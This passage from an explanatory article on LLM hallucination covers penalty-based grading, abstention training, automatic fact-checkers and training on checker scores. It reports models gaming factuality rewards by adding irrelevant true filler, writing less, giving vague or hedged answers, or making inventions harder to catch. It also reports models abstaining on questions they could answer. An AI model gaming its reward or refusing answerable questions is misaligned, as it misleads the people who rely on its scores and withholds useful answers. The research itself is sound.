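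These experiments used questions with known answers, so they show the effect of how a grader scores an error, not how often a rater misses one. The two problems can also combine. Under a ternary reward, the case above in which an abstention scores 0, raters who missed more than 37.5% of fabrications would still reward guessing when a guess is right one time in five.

### Stating the penalty in advance

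Kalai and colleagues propose that each benchmark question state how confident the model should be before it answers, as a target $t$. A right answer would score 1 point, "I don't know" would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. With that penalty, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model's confidence is above $t$, by the same reasoning as for OpenAI's ranking of outcomes.

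For a target of 75%, the formula gives 3. The September 2025 paper prints 2, which appears to be a slip, since 2 would correspond to a target of about 67%. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT in March 2026, repeats the general formula, which again gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues list several exams that penalize wrong answers or once did, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Their main addition is to state the penalty in the question, so that one model can adapt to different penalties. Otherwise, a model that often abstains would score better under some penalties and a model that rarely abstains would score better under others, so developers would have to agree on the right penalty. Stating the penalty also lets a tester ask the same questions with several penalties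 and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises and whether its answers are accurate enough for each one.

They also want to change the tests developers already care about instead of adding new ones. That is more ambitious, because the owners of those tests and leaderboards would have to agree.

Adoption so far seems limited. According to Horokh and Rizzo, Anthropic used an evaluation in 2026 that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong one. This improves on right-or-wrong grading, but it fixes the target at 50%, so a model that is 51% sure should still guess. Wei and colleagues score their models the same way and cite earlier research that did too. Fewer evaluations state the rule in the prompt, though Kalai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and others that does.

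The lecture notes describe a small experiment that shows why the grading rule might affect whether developers use a fix for hallucination. Kalai's team tested a simple method in which a model answers twice and replies "I don't know" if the answers disagree. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Hallucinations fell, but so did accuracy. When the prompt didn't state the scoring rule, the models using this method got lower net scores than the originals. When it did, all the models abstained more and those using the method scored higher than the originals.

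No single penalty suits every question. The notes contrast a wrong expansion of "PGGB" with a wrong load limit for an elevator, and point out that even a birthday matters if a hospital uses it to identify a patient. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the task and the user. They argue that a stated target allows objective grading even if the target is arbitrary.

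Raters could apply the same rule to preference data, but missed fabrications would weaken it. If raters catch a share $c$ of wrong answers and let the rest pass as right, a penalty of $k$ makes answering worthwhile whenever

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{c(1+k)}.$$

With perfect raters this is the target the developer intended. The table shows what happens with less than perfect ones.

| Penalty | Intended target | Target if raters catch 50% | Target if raters catch 21% |
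|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None | None |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | None |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 52% |

"None" means that guessing earns more reward on average than declining to answer, however unlikely the guess is to be right. A developer who knows what share of inventions raters catch could compensate with a heavier penalty. But the penalty applies only to the inventions raters notice, so it would also give the model more incentive to make its inventions convincing.

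### Evidence from trained chatbots

None of this shows that training on raters' preferences has made real chatbots fabricate more. Few studies isolate the effect, and their results conflict.

The most familiar evidence of harm comes from OpenAI's plots, which show GPT-4 losing calibration during reinforcement learning. A summary of Vempala's talk on work by Kalai and colleagues makes the stronger claim that post-training destroys calibration by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

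GPT-4's plots can't establish that, because reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even if its graders never make a mistake. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60%, and A is right on 60% of such questions. Choosing A every time earns the most reward, so training pushes its probability towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The plots also come from four-option questions with no way to abstain, so they don't measure how often GPT-4 would invent a name when it could say that it didn't know.

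InstructGPT, whose training included raters' preferences, is the best-known evidence on the other side. The raters had put helpfulness first, yet Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on closed-domain tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

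There are three reasons not to extend this result to invented people and papers. First, in closed-domain tasks the rater has the source text, so an addition is much easier to catch than a false reference in an open answer. In the calculation above, $c$ may have been high enough to make inventing a losing strategy. Second, InstructGPT also learned from answers that people wrote, and comparing it with GPT-3 doesn't separate the effect of those answers from the effect of the rankings. Third, raters also measured how often each model added information. If they missed some additions, both rates are too low, and InstructGPT's would be further off if its additions were more convincing.

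Wei and colleagues also tested training with RLHF, which did not eliminate fabrication or consistently make it worse. Without documents, Llama's wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 57.8% and its right answers fell from 32.1% to 20.7%. With documents, its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 49.6% and its right answers rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. Qwen's wrong answers changed by about one percentage point in either setting.

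Some newer chatbots abstain often, which suggests that post-training doesn't always teach models to bluff. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests in Topaz's test of missing references, while the older Sonnet 4.5 declined fewer than 3%. In an OpenAI post about their paper, Kalai and colleagues write that GPT-5 still hallucinates, but significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons first, though this is the company's description of its own product.

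Other new models seem to guess freely. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience, a factual test, of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is presumably the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, because the site also gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, and 57% and 86% of all the questions would add up to more than 100%. If so, GPT-5.5 declined to answer, or answered incompletely, only about 14% of the questions it didn't get right.

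On that reading, GPT-5.5 gave about 0.65 wrong answers for each right one, not 1.51 as the site calculates. The figures are second-hand and deserve caution, but they suggest that developers differ too much to fit a simple trend towards abstention. How often a new model abstains probably depends on how its developer chose to reward it, and developers mostly don't publish those choices.

### Too much caution

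A developer who penalises fabrication heavily can produce a chatbot that declines questions it could have answered. R-Tuning shows how easily this happens. In their version, Wei and colleagues had the model answer each training question 256 times. If it never got the question right, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know". They then trained the model to imitate the resulting answers.

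R-Tuning cut Qwen's wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%, because it had learned to abstain on many questions it used to get right. Training with the ternary reward instead gave almost as few wrong answers (12.9%) and nearly twice as many right ones (18.6%). This is probably because R-Tuning only gives the model refusals to copy, while reinforcement learning compares each refusal with the model's own attempts at the same question. If most of those attempts succeed, refusing scores below average.

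The ternary reward also reduced correct answers. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, Qwen abstained on 91% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its right answers also fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%. Wei and colleagues argue that their method avoids excessive caution because the model recognizes the limits of its knowledge. That fits Llama better than Qwen, since Llama lost only 1.1 points of accuracy on average.

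Whether this is too much caution depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a model is 80% likely to be right on each of 100 questions. With a penalty of 9, it should decline them all, giving up 80 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. That may be sensible for questions about drug doses, but it would make the chatbot nearly useless for film trivia.

Besides refusing, a model can avoid a penalty by giving an answer too vague to be wrong. If a grader gives +1 for any true statement about a stranger's birthday and −1 for any false one, a random date scores −0.995 on average, a random season −0.5 and a random half of the year 0. The highest-scoring answer is that the person was born on some day of the year, which scores 1 and tells the user nothing. Questions with a fixed reference answer mostly prevent this, but checking only for false claims doesn't. Vagueness is harder to spot than refusal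 because a vague answer can still be long and fluent. Raters therefore have to credit useful detail as well as penalise invented detail.

Hedging creates a similar problem. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedged answers to simple questions. If adding "I believe" spares a wrong answer a penalty and doesn't lower the score of a right one, a model should add it to every answer. Kalai and colleagues note that dividing answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers.

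A developer can score hedged answers separately. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.8, an abstention 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −1. These values are made up, but they follow the order in OpenAI's Model Spec. A model that maximises its expected score would abstain when it is less than about 38% likely to be right, hedge between 38% and 71%, and answer without hedging above 71%. If a hedged wrong answer scored 0, the model would never abstain, because a hedged guess with any chance of being right would score better on average than abstaining.

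## Can software do the checking?

Software can already judge factual sentences more accurately than a typical online rater, but it is more reliable when it marks a sentence as accurate than when it marks one as inaccurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI checker that used a search engine on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The checker agreed with careful reference labels on 87.7% of them. Raters recruited online agreed on 75.1% individually and on 80.6% by majority vote.

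This is promising for a developer whose raters miss most errors. But if a checker often flags true claims, penalizing a chatbot for flagged claims would train it to avoid true ones as well.

### Checkers that search the web

Many automatic checkers follow the pattern of SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024. SAFE uses a language model to do much of the work assigned to human raters. The model splits an answer into individual facts and, as *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes, rewrites each one to make sense by itself. It sets aside facts unrelated to the question, writes Google queries for the others and judges whether the results support them.

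*Confirmation bias* (2025) uses a modified version and lists three labels: supported, irrelevant and unsupported. None of them separates a false claim from one that the search couldn't settle.

A very short answer can score well on FActScore's measure, the share of claims with support, so researchers often combine it with a measure of quantity. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims have support and a full answer should have about $K$ supported claims, then

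$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

An answer with ten claims, all supported, has a precision $P$ of 100%. If $K$ is 20, its recall $R_K$ is 50% and its combined score is 67%.

Later checkers changed parts of this procedure. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could settle. It omits SAFE's relevance check because VeriScore's developers thought the check removed too many claims worth verifying. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two faster successors. Once the evidence has been gathered, VeriFastScore uses one small trained model to extract and verify all the claims in about one pass. FaStFact skips the search for claims it can already judge with confidence, and reads longer parts of documents instead of search snippets.

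Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared VeriScore with human judgement in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Two of the researchers separately labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, and the two researchers matched each other on 78%, so overall it did about as well as a second person. But on the claims where both researchers agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, compared with only 65% of its rejections.

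Errors at that rate can considerably change a model's score. VeriScore found support for about 35% of the claims in biographies by Llama 3.1 8B. If the audit's rates applied there, about 57% of the claims had support. In every 100 claims, that would be 34 of the 35 VeriScore accepted and 23 of the 65 it rejected. This correction is rough because the audit mixed answers from six versions of the model and the rates leave out claims on which the two people disagreed.

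The choice of evidence also affects the results. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the models changed. *FactAlign* (2024) had reported that replacing Google with a Wikipedia search made very little difference to SAFE, with a correlation between the two versions of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported claims. These results don't necessarily conflict, because *FactAlign* searched Wikipedia rather than using a single article, and scores can change a lot even when they are highly correlated.

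A newer checker, *FineVerify* (2026), separates "not found" from "contradicted". Human reviewers agreed with 96.6% of 118 judgements by GPT-5-mini and 95.9% of 148 by Gemini 3 Flash. The reviewers checked each judgement against the pages the model had retrieved, so they could confirm that those pages didn't settle a claim, but they couldn't rule out that a better search would have settled it.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

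Checking every claim by search is slow and expensive, and it can't start until the model has finished a sentence. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used search to label examples, then trained a much cheaper detector that doesn't search.

Researchers prompted open models to write long answers full of names, dates and references. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, picked out each of these entities and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity also had to be right in context, so a real person credited with someone else's discovery should fail. The researchers counted entities labelled "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated.

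They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. For each token $i$ it calculates

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the activity at that token in a late layer, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are values learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. Linear probes add almost no computing time because the model produces the activity anyway, and the features for known and unknown names had already suggested that such a signal exists.

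The researchers compared the probes with semantic entropy, which samples several continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they differ. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would score high, but an invented title that a model repeats every time would score low.

The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random invented entity above a random sound one or, for mathematics, a wrong solution above a right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The adapters in the last column are small sets of extra weights that the researchers added to the model and trained along with the probe.

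| Type of answer | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

For long answers, the probes were scored against Claude's labels, so the AUCs measure how well the probes reproduce Claude's judgements, including some of its mistakes. The trivia questions had known answers, so they provide a more independent test. It is also an easier test, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong every time.

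Asking a model whether a sentence it wrote contained a hallucination worked much less well on long answers, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.68. This suggests that the model's internal activity contains information about errors that its answers don't reliably reflect.

### When most flags are false alarms

Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels in two main ways. A human annotator searched for 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84%. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. The researchers also rewrote Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities.

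These rates may look good enough for training, but most entities in a typical answer are sound, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many wrong flags. Let $\pi$ be the share of entities that are invented, $r$ the share of those that the checker catches and $f$ the share of sound entities that it flags. Then

$$P(\text{invented} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 entities are invented. Claude would flag about 81 of them, along with 142 of the 900 others, so only 36% of its flags would be right. That share would rise to 84% if half the entities were invented and fall to 5% if only 1% were.

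A pass is much more informative than a flag. In the same example, Claude passes about 777 entities, of which 19 (2.5%) are invented. Such a checker can help narrow down what a person has to look at, but a developer who penalised every flag would mostly be penalising correct details.

Results could be worse on real answers, whose facts may be harder to look up than those from Wikipedia. The probes can also produce many false alarms. When set to flag 10% of sound entities, the probe with adapters caught 72% of invented ones in Llama 3.3 70B's long answers. If 10% of entities were invented, about 45% of its flags would be correct.

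The researchers also used the probes to make models abstain. If any token's score passed a threshold, the model stopped and replied "I don't know". On short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 21% to 10%. As with the models trained to abstain, whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for an error.

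Probes trained to find invented entities can also miss errors that involve only real ones. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real institution and a real year, but the person may never have been elected. Claude sometimes flagged the whole phrase in such cases. Its labels occasionally referred to text that wasn't in the answer, in one case a figure about an investment by a company the answer never mentioned. The researchers removed these labels by requiring an exact match with the original text.

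### Giving raters an assistant

A person can catch some of a checker's false alarms. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that writes critiques of other models' answers, mainly computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew of at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to improve the critic.

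CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

But the critic also invented bugs. Longer critiques included more real problems but also more imaginary ones, so the researchers had to choose a balance. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and less often added their own. These human-model teams caught about as many bugs as critic models alone and made up fewer.

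CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. It is less clear how well it would check references. A critic can often find a bug by reading the code, but CriticGPT was given only the question and the answer, so to recognise an invented thesis it would need to have learned about the real one in training.

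Jain and colleagues tested splitting fact-checking between software and people. Their software checked each sentence 50 times, took the most common verdict, and used the share of checks that gave that verdict as its confidence. They sent the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less to human raters, whose majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the software. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the software's on the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

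The researchers then showed raters different parts of the checker's work. Search results with selected quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% unaided to 79.3% when the checker was right, and didn't lower it when the checker was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the checker was right, but when it was wrong, raters tended to accept its well-argued mistakes and their accuracy fell below the unaided level.

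With quotations only and enough raters for a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3%. But in a later round, raters had more practice and, without help, were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the checker's verdict and confidence made these raters less accurate.

A rater can also use a chatbot in place of a search engine. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, INLG 2025) compared the two. Forty people each corrected 15 chatbot answers in Chinese. Half of them could use Google, and the other half could use GPT-4o with retrieved sources.

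| Average per person | Google | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 61.8 minutes | 61.1 minutes |
| Tokens deleted | 3,667 | 3,442 |
| Tokens added | 1,695 | 1,575 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only 20 people in each group, the study can't show that the tools are equally good. The results are compatible with Google users deleting from about 17% less to 30% more. The researchers also didn't test whether the corrections were right, so a GPT-4o user who replaced one false date with another would have looked just as thorough.

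People's backgrounds mattered more than the tool. Those from outside computer science deleted about a quarter more text than those in the field, perhaps because many had studied the humanities and the questions were often about history or art.

The study mainly tested having people rewrite answers instead of highlighting errors. Other people had already highlighted errors in the same 150 answers. The rewriters agreed more (0.76, compared with 0.46) and unanimously marked an average of 157 tokens per answer, compared with 30 for the highlighters. Some of this gap may have other causes. Four people rewrote each answer, while up to six had highlighted it, and unanimity is easier with fewer people. The highlighters also used only Wikipedia.

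Counting deleted words also overstates the number of errors. One participant who corrected the name of a director's first film also deleted the next sentence, about a prize, because it referred to the wrong film. Rewriting would still suit preference training, because a developer could pair the corrected answer with the original and know exactly what had changed.

### Training a chatbot on the checker's score

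A developer can also leave raters out and use the checker's score as the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did this at Meta with VeriScore in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). VeriScore originally took about two minutes to check an answer, which is too slow when training requires checking thousands of answers. Running its steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds.

Their reward for an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ have support, is

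$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(\text{answer beats reference}).$$

The first term is close to the share of supported claims, and the second rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model chooses the answer over the untrained model's answer to the same question. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of this reward and tested it on six sets of questions. "Preferred" in the table is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

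| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and some detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and some detail had the highest share of supported claims and the lowest preference rate. It had learned to add true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that few details about his work were available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance largely fixed this, and they chose a model trained this way as their main model. When they put more weight on detail, the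 problem partly returned.

Models can also raise their precision by writing less. When the researchers trained Llama to imitate its own most precise answers, precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. When an answer must rest on supplied pages, another shortcut is to copy text from them. According to *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), earlier research on AI search engines found that answers with more precise citations tended to copy more, and that users found such answers less useful.

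Chen and colleagues did not have people verify their results, because checking long answers by hand costs too much. They used VeriScore's method for both the training reward and the final evaluation, though with different models. A model that learned to write claims VeriScore tends to accept could therefore score well on both without being more accurate.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method and four others. None of the five reproduced in full or gave a substantial gain over the original model in a common test. For the Meta method, precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on a set of general questions, and the number of supported claims fell. The rerun used a tenth of the published training and updated only a small set of added weights, so it is weak evidence against the full method, but it suggests that such limited training isn't enough to produce the gains.

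The rerun shows more about gaming. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, even with the relevance term included. FAITH, another of the five methods, had the highest precision on biographies because its answers were about one short sentence long, with an average of 0.4 supported claims.

On short factual questions, the version trained with the Meta method declined to answer 41% of the time, compared with 81% for the original. Its right answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2% of questions, but its wrong answers rose from about 15% to 53%. A plain "I don't know" scores zero on the precision term, since $F$ and $T$ are both zero, while any answer with a supported claim scores higher. However, the reward may not have caused the change, because Amatya and colleagues found that the earlier stage, in which the model imitates example answers, had already set most of its behaviour.

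### Obscure truths and shared mistakes

VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support for it. Obeso and colleagues similarly counted "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, and Jain and colleagues scored "Unsupported" as inaccurate. This can be reasonable for a reader who wants only checkable claims, but as a training signal it penalises true claims whose supporting evidence is hard to find.

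Chen's precision term divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. An answer with nine supported claims and no unsupported ones scores 9/10, or 0.90. If the model adds a true detail about a little-known dentist and the search finds nothing, the score drops to 9/11, or 0.82. If it instead adds a well-known fact that hardly bears on the question, the score rises to 10/11, or 0.91. The scoring therefore rewards leaving out obscure truths and adding familiar filler.

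A separate label would let a developer give unresolved claims a smaller penalty, or none. Giving none would create a loophole, because invented details about obscure subjects are also hard to refute. Many of the most important cases, such as a title that appears in no catalogue, would be labelled unresolved.

A checker may also share the errors of the model it checks, particularly if the two come from the same family. In Chen's training, a larger Llama model extracted and verified the claims of a smaller one. If both had learned the same misconception from similar training text, the larger model might write a search query that assumes the misconception is true, or misread a page as supporting it. Web search reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a language model still chooses the queries and interprets the results.

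Obeso and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the annotator by comparing labels from Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The probes' AUC changed by only about 0.01. The test is limited because two models from one developer could easily make the same mistakes. If two checkers each miss 20% of inventions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of inventions get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 20% still do.

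A checker can be useful even if it comes from the same family as the model it checks. CriticGPT found bugs that people had missed, even though it started from the same pretrained model as the ChatGPT models in its study. This may be partly because finding a particular fault is easier than writing a faultless answer. But a developer needs some evidence from outside the family, such as human labels or errors planted by people, to know what the checker is missing.

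### Checks that can already run without a person

Software is most dependable when it compares exact records rather than interpreting text. It can check a reference's DOI, title and authors much as a rater would, and confirm that a quotation appears word for word on a page. Jain's team could guarantee to their raters that quotations were exact, but warned that the quoted evidence might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

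| Check | What software can settle | What may need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Whether it leads to the cited work | Whether a work with a dead identifier exists |
| Title | That a work with this exact title exists | Whether a near match is the same work |
| Authors, year and pages | Whether they match the record | Whether a mismatch is a harmless difference between versions |
| Quotation | Whether the words are on the page | Whether the context changes their meaning |
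| Support for the claim | A provisional verdict, with evidence | Disputed or obscure claims and those where errors are costly |

A match is strong evidence that a paper exists, but a failed match needs care because Naser's software rejected some real papers. A developer could reward exact matches automatically and have a person check failures before penalizing them heavily.

Jain's results suggest how software and people could divide the work of checking claims that need interpretation. Based on the checker's confidence, only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, about 15%, went to people. If the same share applied to a comparison with 60 claims, raters would have to look up nine of them. At three minutes each, that would take 27 minutes instead of three hours.

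This division leaves the checker's confident mistakes uncorrected. Its accuracy on the 1,638 sentences that no person checked works out at about 92%, so roughly 125 of its verdicts were wrong. Better raters or more careful instructions for the doubtful cases wouldn't correct these. To find out how common such mistakes are, a developer would need people to check a random sample of the confident verdicts as well.
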